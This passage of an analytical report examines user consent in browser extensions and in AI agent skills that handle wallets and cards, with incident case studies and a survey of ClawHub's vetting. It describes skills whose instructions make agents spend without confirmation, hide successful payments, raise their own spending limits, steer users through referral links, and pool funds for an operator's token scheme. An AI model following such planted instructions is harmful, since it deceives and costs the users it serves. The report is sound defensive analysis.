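On average, 380 days passed between a malicious extension's last update and its removal. The longest gap was eight and a half years, for an extension called TeleApp that Google removed for malware. Google's figure of 25 minutes is much shorter because it reflects easy cases from an earlier period, and because the census relied on a daily crawl, which would miss most extensions that lasted less than an hour.

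The census also undermines Barth's expectation about reputation. Among extensions with ratings, malicious ones had a median score of 4.997 out of 5, compared with 5 for benign ones. Felt and colleagues had hoped that a few expert Android users would warn the rest through reviews, but there is little sign of that in these ratings. Users can judge the wallpaper that a wallpaper extension displays, but hardly any can see what else the extension does.

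### Consent that outlives the software

Chrome installs extension updates automatically, normally without telling the user. This gets security fixes to people who would never install them by hand. But the user's approval stays attached to the extension's store listing, and anyone who controls that listing can use that approval. The original developer may have planned a harmful update from the start. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions*, a study from December 2025, found 154 malicious extensions among 5,551 with an AI theme, and describes developers who first published a harmless version and changed it later.

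A developer can also sell the extension, usually for a price that depends largely on the number of users. The buyer takes over the permissions those users granted to the original developer. If a thief steals the means of publishing updates, neither the users nor the developer have agreed to the thief's control. Skills that authors change after a hub's review raise the same problem. The following cases include one sale and two thefts.

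### The Great Suspender, 2020 to 2021

The Great Suspender saved memory by unloading idle tabs. It had about two million users when its developer, Dean Oemcke, sold it in June 2020 to a buyer he did not name. That October, the new owner published a version that fetched and ran scripts from an outside server. Users noticed that the package in the store no longer matched the extension's public source code. They suspected tracking and advertising fraud, not theft from accounts.

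Microsoft removed the extension from its own store in November, and the owner then released a version without the scripts. Google removed it on 4 February 2021 and disabled it in users' browsers, with a notice that it contained malware. Two million people had given the extension, a tab manager, access to their web pages, and an owner they didn't know controlled that access for several months.

### Cyberhaven, December 2024

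Cyberhaven sells software that stops employees from leaking company data, and its browser extension monitors what they copy into websites. On 24 December 2024, a Cyberhaven employee received an email warning that the extension might be removed from the Chrome Web Store for breaking the rules. According to DomainTools' *Cyberhaven Breach Likely Part of a Long-Term Criminal Campaign*, a link in the email led to a request to give an application called "Privacy Policy Extension" access to the employee's Google account, including permission to publish extensions.

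The security company's employee approved the request, which gave the attacker everything needed to replace the extension. Cyberhaven (2024) explains that the approval page was genuinely Google's, that the attacker never obtained the password, and that Google did not ask for a second login factor even though the employee had one set up.

The malicious version was active from 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December until 2:50 a.m. the next day, about 25 hours (Ting, 2024, *Cyberhaven’s Chrome extension security incident and what we’re doing about it*). It reached Chrome-based browsers that updated automatically in that time. Its main target was Facebook advertising accounts. When a user visited Facebook, the code copied their access token, cookies and details of any advertising account, and sent them to the attacker. Such an account is usually linked to a card or credit line, so a thief can use it to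 buy advertisements at the owner's expense.

Cyberhaven was one of many victims. The UAE Cyber Security Council (2025) counted at least 36 compromised extensions by 2 January. Together they had about 2.6 million users, many of whom would not have received a malicious version or had an advertising account to steal. Cyberhaven gave no figure for money lost in its first two statements.

### Trust Wallet, December 2025

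The Trust Wallet extension stores cryptocurrency keys, so the thief could steal the money directly. It had about one million users (The Hacker News, 2025). The company, which belongs to the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, believes the theft began in November 2025 with Sha1-Hulud, an attack that spread through shared software packages and exposed Trust Wallet's developers' secrets. These included an API key for publishing to the Chrome Web Store, which let the attacker upload a new version of the extension without the company's internal approval.

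Version 2.68 went live at 12:32 p.m. UTC on 24 December. When a user unlocked the extension, the added code decrypted the recovery phrase of every wallet in it and sent the phrases to a web address that looked like the company's own analytics service. A wallet's private keys can be rebuilt from its recovery phrase, which is a list of words. Koi, a security company, points out that early reports understated the danger by mentioning only users who had imported a recovery phrase, since unlocking an old wallet was enough to expose its phrase.

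Trust Wallet first estimated the loss at $7 million, then raised it to about $8.5 million from 2,520 wallet addresses, an average of roughly $3,400 each. The Hacker News reports that the company counted 2,596 addresses. Trust Wallet said it would reimburse the victims voluntarily, and Changpeng Zhao, a co-founder of Binance, backed the promise. The company then had to work out which claims were valid. It received more than 5,000, about twice the number of affected addresses, and was still checking them case by case when it published its account. Apple and Amazon could match each charge to a customer, but a blockchain address doesn't identify its owner, and someone who has stolen a recovery phrase can prove control of the wallet as well as the owner can.

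### What the store's remedies would have stopped

Google reviews extensions and their updates before publishing them, and the malicious versions of both Cyberhaven's extension and Trust Wallet's passed review. Each was a copy of the legitimate extension with a small addition. The Cyberhaven version downloaded its list of target websites after installation, so a reviewer reading the package could not have seen that Facebook was on the list. The Trust Wallet version used a common analytics library and changed where the data went. A reviewer who compared it with the previous version might have noticed the unfamiliar web address, but would still have had to recognise it as hostile.

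Google also seems to have missed simpler clues, such as similarities between extensions. Hsu and colleagues found nine screenshot extensions with the same background code. Google removed three of them for policy violations on three separate dates over two months, though none had changed in between. *Did I Vet You Before?* (Moreno, 2024) reports that 86% of the extensions Google removed for breaking its rules closely resembled ones it had already vetted. Better matching would catch extensions similar to ones already removed, but it would be less effective against a trusted extension that a thief has altered for the first time.

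Disabling an extension when it asks for new permissions is the only remedy that gives the user another chance to consent. *Passwords and FIDO2 Are Meant To Be Secret* (2025) argues that permissions remain useful after a hijacking because the attacker has to work within the existing ones. This would limit an attacker who hijacked something like Gmail Checker. It was no obstacle at Cyberhaven, whose extension already had the access the attacker wanted, or at Trust Wallet, whose extension contained the recovery phrases. The rule protects users least when they have granted an extension broad access, and those extensions are the most worth hijacking.

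Chrome also offers a permission called activeTab, which gives an extension access to the current tab only after the user clicks on the extension. The access ends when the user moves to another site. Users can impose a similar limit on extensions that ask for access to every site. This limit would have suited many tools that act on request, such as a screenshot button. It would have sharply reduced what The Great Suspender's buyer could see, though features that relied on reading pages would have worked less well. It would not have suited a data-leak monitor, which has to run without the employee turning it on. Limiting Trust Wallet's access to websites would not have protected the keys that the extension itself stored.

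Manifest V3, the current version of Chrome's extension rules, requires developers to include all executable code in the package they submit. Kapravelos and colleagues had recommended something similar in 2014, so that reviewers could examine all the code an extension would run. The rule prohibits what The Great Suspender's new owner did. But Manifest V3 still lets extensions download data, so it would not have stopped the Cyberhaven attack, in which the harmful code was in the package and only its instructions about targets came from outside. Researchers who analyzed Trust Wallet's version 2.68 found that the code that stole the phrases was also in the package.

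Many developers objected to a different part of Manifest V3. Previously, an ad blocker could inspect each request the browser was about to make and decide whether to cancel it. Under Manifest V3, it must instead give Chrome a list of rules to apply in advance, and Chrome limits their number and complexity. Developers of ad blockers said this would make their tools weaker and slower to adapt, and noted that Google earns most of its money from advertising. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, added that extensions could still observe requests even though they could no longer block them, so the change would do little to stop extensions from spying on users.

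That last objection is valid, within limits. The change to request blocking reduces what an extension can do to a page's traffic, and Google also defended it as a way to improve speed, but an extension with access to a page can still copy its contents. The ban on remote code has a much clearer security benefit, and Google could have introduced it separately. It is less certain how much ad blockers have lost. *Agentic AI* (2026) notes that extension developers disagree about this, and that uBlock Origin, a popular blocker, still works fully on Firefox, which kept the older method.

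Google's last resort is to remove an extension from the store and disable it remotely. Google did this to The Great Suspender about four months after the harmful version appeared, and some users lost the tabs it had suspended. Cyberhaven and Trust Wallet published clean versions within days, which reached users through the same automatic updates that had delivered the malicious ones. The clean versions could not recover what the attackers had already copied, so Cyberhaven told customers to change their passwords, and Trust Wallet told users to move any remaining funds to a new wallet.

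## Skills with wallets and cards, from October 2025: authority without a permission request

Android and Chrome both made developers declare what their software could reach, and blocked anything left undeclared. Anthropic did neither when it introduced agent skills on 16 October 2025, so skills could use whatever access the user's session had. That was reasonable for filling in PDF forms, where a mistake usually wastes a few minutes. But by 18 December, when Anthropic published the format as an open standard, the partners offering skills included Stripe, which processes card payments, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic launches enterprise Agent Skills and opens the standard*. By 20 December, OpenAI had added skills to the documentation for Codex, its coding agent (Willison, 2025).

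The number of skills then grew faster than anyone was likely to review them. Ling, Zhong and Huang (2026), in *Agent Skills*, counted 2,179 on skills.sh on 16 January 2026 and 40,285 on 5 February, an average of about 1,900 new skills a day. Pandey and colleagues cite a March count of 238,180 different skills across three platforms and GitHub. Ling and colleagues sorted theirs into twenty categories, none for payments, so their survey doesn't show how many skills handle money. They also found that 46% shared a name with at least one other listing, so a wallet skill's name is a poor guide to who wrote it.

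### A field that only removes prompts

The only header field in the open standard that affects permissions is "allowed-tools". Agent Skills defines it as a list of tools that are "pre-approved to run" and marks the field as experimental.

In Claude Code, the approval lasts until the user's next message, and invoking the skill again renews it. The field doesn't block any tools, so it can only reduce how often the agent asks for permission, and Anthropic warns that a skill can "grant itself broad tool access". If a skill's author lists the exact command that starts a script in the skill's folder, Claude Code runs the script without asking, and a payment made inside the script brings up no separate prompt.

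Restricting a skill's tools requires other mechanisms. Users can write rules in their Claude Code settings that deny a tool to every skill, and an organisation can have Claude Code ignore the pre-approvals in its employees' skills. Claude Code also recognises a "disallowed-tools" field, which withholds tools until the user's next message. This field is not part of the open standard, and it only helps if the skill's author includes it.

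The "allowed-tools" field pre-approves tools, but its name suggests a limit, and some people have read it as one. A skill on SkillsMP that teaches agents about permissions presents the field as a way to restrict access and gives a supposedly read-only skill as an example. skills.sh's *send-usdc* (2026) shows that a security scanner, Gen Agent Trust Hub, made the same mistake in May 2026. It rated a skill for sending money as safe, partly because the field "scoped" what the skill could run.

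An author also cannot use the field to state that a skill reads an API key or relies on a saved card, because it takes only the names of tools and shell commands. The header's "compatibility" field accepts up to 500 characters of free text about what a skill requires. An author could mention a key there, but no program can reliably check such a sentence against the skill's files. Developers have proposed fields for credentials and permissions in the standard's repository. Pandey and colleagues list four such proposals, all still open in late August 2026.

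### What 6,309 skills could do, and what their authors declared

Pandey and colleagues measured how skill authors use the pre-approval field and what their skills can do. They took 3,947 listings from SkillsMP and 2,362 from ClawHub, excluding the most popular skills, which others already examine, and those that nobody installs. In July and August 2026, a language model (Claude Haiku 4.5 for most of them) read every file in each skill and noted any capability it found evidence of, such as running shell commands or reading a credential. Simple automatic checks searched for hard-coded secrets, invisible characters and similar signs. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in an isolated environment while the researchers recorded its commands and network traffic. A model from another company, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, assessed most of the recordings.

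Half the skills could use a shell, 31% could send data over the network, and 13% could access credentials. Pandey and colleagues don't say how many of those credentials were for wallets or cards. They single out 397 skills that combined credential access with an outgoing connection. A thief needs both to steal a key, but a legitimate payment skill also needs both, so hubs would have to read these skills individually to tell which are malicious. The trial runs recorded much less activity, with credential reads for 344 skills, or about 5%, but a single run exercises only a few of the things a skill can do.

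The study scored malicious intent separately from exposure, which measures how much damage a skill's reach could allow, whatever its author intended.

| Level of exposure | Judged benign | Judged suspicious | Judged malicious | All skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 561 | 34 | 154 | 749 |
| High | 745 | 75 | 52 | 872 |
| Medium | 1,007 | 23 | 0 | 1,030 |
| Low | 3,658 | 0 | 0 | 3,658 |
| All levels | 5,971 | 132 | 206 | 6,309 |

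At the top two levels of exposure, 1,306 skills had a benign verdict, about four times the number that the scanner flagged. A hub that removed every skill flagged as suspicious or malicious would still keep all 1,306. Popular skills were no safer on ClawHub, where the share of skills carrying some risk rose from 62% in the least downloaded group to 70% in the most downloaded, probably because people prefer skills that do more.

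To check the benign verdicts, the researchers read every file in 140 randomly chosen skills that had been judged benign. They found no missed threats, which implies that at most about 2.1% of the benign verdicts are wrong. The evidence is weaker for the 1,306 alone, because only about 31 of the 140 would have come from that group, and finding no threats in 31 skills is compatible with an error rate of up to about 9%. Even at that rate, the great majority of the 1,306 would be ordinary tools with broad access.

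The researchers could parse the headers of 6,061 skills, and 770 had an entry in the pre-approval field. They compared each entry with what the skill could do, leaving out credentials because the field has no term for them. In 457 cases, or 59%, the skill could do something the entry omitted. In 304 cases, the entry listed something the skill did not appear to need, and 157 entries had both faults. Authors on ClawHub used the field almost twice as often as those on SkillsMP, but 88% of their entries were incomplete, compared with 31% on SkillsMP.

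The paper describes the incomplete entries as understating what a skill can do. This is a little unfair to skill authors, because under the standard an entry lists the tools to pre-approve, not everything the skill can do. An author who leaves out the shell so that the agent will still ask before using it is helping the user. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that only the opposite error, listing a tool the skill doesn't need, changes what the agent may do without asking. For consent, the larger problem is that seven in eight skills have no entry at all, and that even a complete and accurate entry would not cover access to money.

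All these figures are rough. A model assigned the labels, and when the researchers scanned 89 listings a second time, 16% received a different verdict. The sample was not random, and one publisher accounts for 266 of the listings. Three of the five authors work for Metano Labs, which built and operates the scanner, and no outside party has evaluated it. The company has not released the scans or the instructions it gave the model. The count of 770 is the most dependable figure because it requires only reading the header, while the 59% depends on the model's judgement of what each skill could do.

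### Why authors stopped asking for too much

Under-declaration is the opposite of the over-requesting that researchers had found in phone apps, browser extensions and voice-assistant apps. Those platforms enforced their permissions, so a developer who left one out soon saw the software fail and added it.

A skill's author gets no such correction, because the agent can use the shell even if the entry omits it, perhaps after a prompt. An author whose settings already allow shell commands won't even see the prompt. The types of error that Pandey and colleagues found fit this explanation. Skill authors often listed file reading when the skill didn't need it, but omitted shell and network access. The tool for reading files has an obvious name, whereas a network connection may be buried in a script.

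Developers of Android apps and Chrome extensions also had a reason to request more permissions than they needed, because asking for a new one later interrupted updates. Skill authors have no reason to request permissions early, because they can add a wallet to the second version of a skill without changing its header.

### Coinbase's wallet skills

Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, announced wallets for agents on 11 February 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Debuts Crypto Wallet Infrastructure for AI Agents*. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI Skills* lists seven skills for these wallets, which cover signing in, adding money, sending USDC, trading tokens, finding and paying for online services, and charging other agents for a service. Once the user installs the skills, the agent needs "no additional wiring". The user still has to sign in and put money in the wallet, so Coinbase obtains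 consent when the user connects the credential.

It is less careful about individual payments. Heurist's *send-usdc* (2026) reproduces the skill for sending money as it stood in March 2026. The pre-approval field lists three commands, for checking the wallet's status, checking its balance, and sending funds. The send command's entry ends in a wildcard, so it covers any amount and any recipient. The description tells the agent to use the skill when "you or the user want to send money", where "you" means the agent. The header also lets the model invoke the skill without the user naming it.

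As written, this header would let an agent in Claude Code send money without asking the user, within whatever limits the wallet service applies. Tessl, a site that checks skills against the standard, rejects the entry because Coinbase formatted it incorrectly, and another agent that reads the field strictly might ignore it and still ask the user.

The prompt that Coinbase tried to remove would have shown the amount and the payee, the facts a user most needs, because a command to send 10 USDC to a named address contains both. A prompt to run a script usually shows only the script's name. Skill authors can use this field to stop the agent from asking before it spends from a wallet, but not to state that the skill has access to one.

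Coinbase's instructions require the agent to check the format of the amount and address, to stop an attacker from slipping extra shell commands into them. They don't require it to show the payment to the user. They are also inconsistent about whether a number without a decimal point means millionths of a dollar, as the rule states, or whole dollars, as in the first example, where "1" means one dollar. An agent that followed the rule when the user meant dollars would pay too little, which is safer than paying too much, but a user who saw the amount first could catch an error in either direction.

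Other companies have tried to supply the missing label. Heurist, which runs a skill marketplace, lists the skill's access level as high and its required permissions as "Signs Transactions" and "Portfolio Access". The security company Socket, in an audit in skills.sh's *send-usdc* (2026), called the skill benign in purpose but high-risk in impact. Snyk, another security company, flagged it on Tessl for direct access to money. These descriptions are accurate and would be useful to someone about to install the skill, but they appear on particular websites, and a user who installs the skill with a command may see none of them.

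skills.sh listed about 3,000 installs of the skill, and copies circulate elsewhere. According to Coinbase's notes for contributors, reproduced by Ecosyste.ms, each skill names a fixed version of the wallet program. But a copy on SkillsMP pre-approves the latest version, so its users run Coinbase's newest release even if it came out after they installed the skill. This weakness is common. In Pandey and colleagues' study, 99% of the skills that relied on other software left at least one version open. The effect is much like Chrome's automatic updates, except that no store reviews the change to the skill.

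### Rules, cards and override flags

ClawVault, a payment service for agents, lets the user set rules in advance. Payments within the rules go through automatically, and the user must approve any others in the messaging app Telegram or on a dashboard. ClawHub's *ClawVault Payments* (2026) carries a warning from the hub's automated reviewer that an agent could spend real money without asking at the moment of purchase. The reviewer reads a skill's files without running them. Its warning is correct, but a standing permission is meant to allow such purchases. Whether the user has consented depends on who set the rules and how strict they are, which the skill's files don't show.

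ClawVault can also issue a temporary Visa card and return its number, expiry date and security code to the agent. The author warns against recording these details, but they enter the conversation as soon as the agent receives them, so logs or other tools could expose them. Misuse of a temporary card would do less damage than misuse of the user's ordinary card. The service itself also requires the user's approval for payments outside the rules, even if the model misbehaves.

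ClawPurse, a cryptocurrency wallet, has a sensible safeguard, a list of trusted recipients. But ClawHub's *ClawPurse* (2026) points out that the author's examples for agents add a flag that skips the confirmation step, and mention another that overrides the list. Agents learn what to do from these examples, so a flag that an experienced programmer would use occasionally could become the normal way to pay. The user who drew up the list might not know that the agent can bypass it. The reviewer advised keeping very little money in the wallet.

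Other developers have the agent ask the user before every payment. MetaMask's *Pay for paywalled APIs (x402)* describes a wallet skill that has the agent show the user the asset, amount, network and recipient, and pay only after the user approves. ClawHub's *Agentic Money* (2026) describes a skill that passed ClawHub's review and requires the agent to display similar details, get confirmation and stay within a spending cap.

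That pass deserves some scepticism. Agentic Money's user stores a private key, the most dangerous of the credentials, where the skill's code can use it. The confirmation requirement is only an instruction to the model, which can still sign a payment if it overlooks it. ClawVault received a warning even though it appears to enforce its rules on its own servers. ClawHub's review gives much more credit for asking first than for a limit that holds when the agent fails to ask.

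### AgentWallet

AgentWallet combines several ways to avoid asking the user about spending. Its maker, Frames, hosts the cryptocurrency wallets on its own servers, so the agent never sees the private keys. The agent uses the wallets mainly through x402, a protocol that lets software pay websites. When a program requests a paid page or search, the website replies with a price, and the program pays and sends the request again. ClawHub counted about 1,500 downloads of its copy of the skill.

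ClawHub's *Agent Wallet* gives the skill's full text. Suppose a user connected AgentWallet last month and now asks the agent to search for recent writing about AI agents. (Frames's own example is a search like this, priced at one cent.) The agent opens a settings file on the user's machine and finds the access token saved at sign-up. It sends Frames's server the query and the address of a paid search service. The server contacts the service, receives the price, signs a payment from the user's wallet, repeats the request and returns the results with a receipt. The user sees a list of articles and may never learn that the search cost money.

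ClawHub's automated reviewer issued a warning on 10 May 2026. ClawHub's *Agent Wallet* (2026) lists four findings: a token is saved, no confirmation is required, instructions are replaced from a remote address, and successful operations are not reported.

The token lets later sessions skip connecting a credential. The user entered a six-digit code at the start, so this step once involved real consent. But Frames tells the agent not to ask for an email address again if the file contains a token. Any other program that can read the file can also spend from the wallet. The skill's header, which Implexa's *AgentWallet* reproduces, doesn't mention the token.

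Paid requests don't require the user to approve each payment. The agent can ask the server for the cost first, but Frames makes this optional. The header has no pre-approval line, so a user with strict settings would probably see a prompt before the agent contacted the server. That prompt would show a web request without a price, because the price arrives only in the website's reply. The user would be approving a payment without knowing the amount, and might not recognise it as a payment.

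Frames provides a spending policy, such as a maximum of $25 per transaction. This would be a useful standing permission if the user alone could change it. But according to the skill's instructions, the token used to make payments can also change the policy, so the agent can raise its own limit without the user's approval. ClawHub's reviewer advised users to set strict spending policies but did not mention this problem, which makes the advice much less useful.

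A second file, intended for periodic checks, contains commands that download new instructions from Frames's server and write them over the old ones, so the skill can change without being reinstalled. The new instructions can tell the agent to pay for different things, and neither the user nor ClawHub will have approved them. Chrome's ban on remote code addressed a similar weakness in extensions, but in a skill, prose alone can change what the agent does with money.

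The same file includes an instruction for the agent not to tell users about "normal successful operations". Frames may have wanted to spare users routine messages, but a successful payment is a normal operation for a wallet. The instruction weakens users' ability to withdraw consent, since someone who doesn't know that the agent has been spending has no reason to stop it. The instruction doesn't skip any of the four points of consent.

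The text also describes a rewards scheme in which users earn 50 points for a first transaction, 10 for each day of activity and 100 for a weekly streak. The agent reads this offer while deciding whether to use a paid service, whereas a shop's loyalty offer is made to the customer. It is an odd offer to show to software that can pay, though there is no sign that any agent has spent money to collect points.

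None of this is theft, and skills.sh's *agentwallet* (2026) reports that Socket found no clear sign of malware in Frames's own copy of the skill in March 2026, though it recommended strict user approval. Users would have found it harder to judge the skill from its labels. On 30 April ClawHub showed one scanner's result as "No suspicious patterns detected". On 12 May another ClawHub page had the heading "Pass" above an explanation of why a different scanner had flagged the skill as suspicious. ClawKit's *agentwallet*, in a separate directory, labels the skill "Official Verified" and rates its safety at four out of five.

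### The case for paying without asking

Developers have a good argument against asking users to approve every payment. If an agent consults 200 sources at a cent each, it spends two dollars, and few people would want to answer 200 questions to control that. Payments can also be far smaller, since Circle, which issues USDC, supports transfers of a millionth of a dollar. Asking about each payment would train users to click without reading, as Android's permission lists did.

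The developers propose to limit the total at risk instead. Coinbase's *Agentic Wallet CLI* describes a separate wallet with adjustable caps for each session and each transaction, and keys that stay on Coinbase's systems. ForkLog quotes two of the wallet's developers, Reppel and Nickerson, as saying that an agent that finds an opportunity at three in the morning can move funds "without additional confirmation" because the user has already granted permission and set limits.

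This seems right for very small payments from a wallet that the user has deliberately filled. Someone who puts $20 in a separate wallet for an agent's searches has agreed to a maximum loss, which even the FTC's order against Apple did not require for future charges. The user knows which account is at risk and can stop by not adding more money.

The argument covers only some of what the skills allow. Hardly anyone sends money to other people 200 times a day, so it doesn't justify pre-approving Coinbase's send command. A trade at three in the morning might involve most of the balance. A cap on each payment does little if the number of payments is unlimited, as Amazon's customers found when the company required a password only for single charges over $20. At AgentWallet's example limit of $25, forty payments come to $1,000. The advice to keep a small balance works only if the user follows it,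 since a wallet skill works just as well when the wallet holds someone's savings. Caps and signed mandates enforced outside the skill are a separate matter from what its instructions recommend.

### Later versions

Coinbase has since combined its wallet functions into a single skill, *agentic-wallet*, which directs the agent to separate reference files for signing in, sending, trading and paying for services. It supports more tokens and networks than the March version. A person who installs it to check a balance also installs instructions for sending and trading. Its shared rules cover input formats, expired sign-ins and low balances, but not asking the user to confirm a payment.

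Frames has made larger changes. The version of *agentwallet* on skills.sh appears to be newer than ClawHub's copy, since it supports more networks. The agent must now show the user the details and wait for explicit approval before transferring funds, calling a blockchain program or signing a message. It must also notify the user of updates without changing the existing files. If the model follows these rules, users again approve the largest payments and new instructions. But paid web requests still need no confirmation, and the token used to pay for them can still be used to change the spending policy.

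The copy that ClawHub reviewed in May has none of these improvements. But its update commands fetch the skill from the address where Frames publishes the current text, so a user who installed the old copy and let the agent run them has presumably received the new version, including its rule against overwriting files.

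## Thefts through skill hubs and the vetting that followed, January to November 2026

Coinbase and Frames are identifiable companies, and their wallet skills do roughly what the listings describe. In the last days of January 2026, other publishers began uploading many skills to ClawHub that were falsely presented as tools for trading tokens or tracking wallets. Publishing required only a GitHub account at least a week old. *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (OpenSourceMalware, 2026) found no evidence that ClawHub scanned uploads. OpenSourceMalware's researchers found their first malicious skill within minutes of looking.

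### ClawHavoc

Koi (2026) audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341 of them malicious. It attributed 335 of these to a single campaign it named ClawHavoc. Nearly half of the 335 posed as tools for cryptocurrency or for Polymarket, a site where people bet on future events. They supposedly managed a wallet, revealed what well-informed traders were buying, or found "lost" bitcoin. Others supposedly summarised YouTube videos, connected to Gmail or kept the user's software up to date, and 29 imitated the name of ClawHub's own installer.

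The professional-looking documentation told users to install a helper program before the skill would work. The helper was malware. Koi identified the Mac version as Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It copies saved passwords, browser data, documents, login keys for other computers, and data from more than 60 cryptocurrency wallet programs. OpenSourceMalware thought its Mac sample belonged to a different family, NovaStealer, but lists much the same targets, including the API keys that control accounts on cryptocurrency exchanges. The Windows helper could record keystrokes.

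A few of the 341 skills worked differently. Two really did search Polymarket, but a line in their working code gave the attacker control of the machine. A supposed weather tool read the file where OpenClaw kept its keys and sent the contents to an outside address.

ClawHavoc's malware took passwords and wallet files directly from the machine, so even people who had never connected a wallet to OpenClaw could lose one. It did not need the agent's authority to spend money, so a spending limit on the agent would not have protected them. The victims had agreed to install the skill and to run, or let the agent run, a program described in the skill as essential. But they thought they were setting up a wallet tracker and did not know what they were granting.

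OpenClaw's advice to read a skill before enabling it might have helped a little. OpenSourceMalware notes that many of the harmful commands were in plain text in the first paragraph of SKILL.md. But they looked like an ordinary set-up step, which plenty of legitimate software requires.

Neither Koi nor OpenSourceMalware says how much money was lost. OpenSourceMalware reports almost 7,000 downloads for the busiest account, and Snyk reports 7,743 for one fake called "clawhub", which came off the hub on 3 February. Download counts are a poor guide to the number of victims, because a download did no harm until someone ran the helper, and publishers can inflate the counters.

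OpenSourceMalware reported 386 malicious skills from seven accounts, one of which had published 354, while Koi reported 341. Neither company explains the difference, but dates and scope probably account for most of it. OpenSourceMalware kept adding skills to its list until 3 February, while uploads continued, and grouped them by publisher. Koi checked the hub's whole catalogue at a single point in time and included skills that OpenSourceMalware does not list, such as the weather tool. OpenSourceMalware's list of the first 30 skills also includes three that it marks as not malicious.

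Other estimates differ much more. By 16 February, Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. This was more than double its earlier count, but the share had fallen from 12% to under 8%. Some of the new ones posed as security scanners. The security company Bitdefender found that about 17% of the skills it analysed from the platform's first weeks were malicious, whereas *ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 skills, classed 49 (2%) as likely malicious. A few accounts could publish hundreds of near-identical copies in a weekend, so the share depended heavily on the day of the count.

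The *ClawdPwned* audit reports that a skill called "buy-anything" harvests full card details and makes purchases on its own. This skill is harder to judge than the fake wallet trackers, because a shopping skill needs payment details and a user who installs one with that name presumably wants it to buy things. The name alone doesn't establish consent, which depends on where the card details go, what the skill buys and whether the user sets a limit.

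### Two schemes that needed no malware

Unit 42, the research team at security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May 2026, after the hub had added scanners. It found five harmful skills that users could still download. Three delivered malware for stealing passwords and wallets, much as ClawHavoc had. The other two, money-radar and letssendit, used instructions to the agent to make money for their operators.

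The first, money-radar, presented itself as an adviser on overseas banks, brokers, cryptocurrency exchanges and money-transfer services for people in mainland China, Hong Kong and Singapore. The skill's instructions required the agent to fetch a list of about 60 products from the operator's website before answering any financial question. Each product had a referral link, which pays a commission when someone signs up through it, and the agent had to use these links every time. By editing the list, the operator could change what every user's agent recommended without publishing a new version of the skill.

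The money-radar skill could not move money. The user still chose the bank, opened the account and made the deposit, so a system that checked only payments would have found nothing wrong. But the agent gave a sales pitch to users who had asked for a comparison. Anyone who opened the skill's file could read the instruction about referral links, in Chinese, but this was weak disclosure because the agent presented the recommendation as its own advice. The Split Screen browser extension had also earned secret commissions, but on purchases its users had already decided to make, whereas money-radar's commissions could influence which company people trusted with their savings.

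The second, letssendit, did use the agents' financial authority. It directed each agent to send SOL, the Solana blockchain's currency, to a wallet the operator controlled. Once enough agents had joined, the operator bought a new token called SENDIT at its lowest price, before allocating any to the agents. The token then went on public sale at pump.fun, a site where a formula raises a token's price as people buy it. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real interest, and the operator could sell to them at a profit. Unit 42 calls this front-running (trading ahead of customers whose orders the trader already knows about) and compares it to a pump-and-dump, in which promoters push up a price to sell.

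Someone who installed letssendit may well have wanted to join a token launch, and must have connected a wallet holding some SOL. Unit 42 says that the agents pooled the money autonomously, so users probably did not approve each transfer. Even a prompt with the exact amount and the receiving wallet would not have shown them that the operator was buying first. The people who bought the token on pump.fun had not installed anything, and none of the four points of consent applied to them. Unit 42 doesn't say how many agents took part or how much anyone lost.

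Vetting had missed all five skills, in different ways. Scanning for malware was the wrong check for money-radar and letssendit, because the harm was in their instructions to the agent. The text review failed to detect the false prerequisite in two fake assistants for TradingView, a site for market charts, although more than 300 ClawHavoc skills had used the same one. The malware scan missed the fifth skill, which users could still download in mid-May even though the security company JFrog had described it publicly in March. After Unit 42 reported the five skills, ClawHub deleted them and banned the accounts.

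### How ClawHub checks a skill

ClawHub's first automated scanner came from VirusTotal, a service that runs files through dozens of antivirus programs. OpenClaw announced the partnership in February 2026. ClawHub packed each skill into a single file and computed its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the package does. If VirusTotal had no analysis for that fingerprint, ClawHub uploaded the whole package. A language model based on Google's Gemini then analyzed the instructions and scripts and described what they did. ClawHub approved skills that the model classified as benign, put a warning on suspicious ones, and blocked downloads of malicious ones. It rescanned every active skill daily.

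However, the scan ran only after the skill appeared on the hub. OpenClaw also said that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because an instruction in ordinary language doesn't match any known virus. The TradingView fakes showed that this weakness was real.

ClawHub has changed the process several times since. It announced a partnership with the chipmaker NVIDIA in June to help screen skills. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* lists VirusTotal among the checks, while the current version of OpenClaw's *Security Audits* has a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent in its place. A skill now goes through these steps:

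1. The publisher signs in and submits a folder. ClawHub checks that the account may publish under the chosen name and that the files are in order. A user-written guide on ClawHub gives 14 days as the minimum age of the GitHub account, not one week.
2. ClawHub stores the release as pending. According to OpenClaw's *Publishing*, nobody can find or install it until the security checks pass.
3. ClawHub's own static rules search the files for known patterns, such as code that steals passwords. In the earlier version of the audits page, a match was evidence for a later stage and did not block the skill by itself.
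4. NVIDIA's SkillSpector combines static rules with language models, which look for hidden instructions and for differences between what the skill declares and what it does. Tencent's scanner, AI-Infra-Guard, uses a model that reads the files, lists possible problems and then reviews its own list.
5. ClawScan, ClawHub's own reviewer, considers the whole package together with the other scanners' findings. It asks whether the skill's powers are disclosed, fit its stated purpose and are in proportion to it.
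6. ClawHub publishes a status (pass, review, warn or malicious) and a separate risk level. It does not publish a release that the checks find malicious, or one whose checks time out or fail repeatedly.
7. After publication, signed-in users can report a skill. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* explains that ClawHub can then hide the listing, hold the publisher's later releases for review, or ban the account.

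Holding a release until it passes is the biggest improvement, because it protects the first people to install a skill as well as later ones. The Tencent scanner that ClawHub uses cannot inspect compiled Python files, so until Tencent fixes this, ClawHub sensibly rejects any skill that contains them.

The separate risk level partly makes up for the skill format's lack of a permission label. It describes how much power a skill would have when used as intended, much like the exposure score in the study by Pandey and colleagues, but it doesn't specifically show whether the skill can spend money. ClawHub has a finance category that covers payments, banking and shopping, but publishers choose their own categories, and a skill published without one appears under "other". Publishers cannot use "verified", "trusted" or "official" as topic labels, which prevents them from using those labels to endorse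 their own skills.

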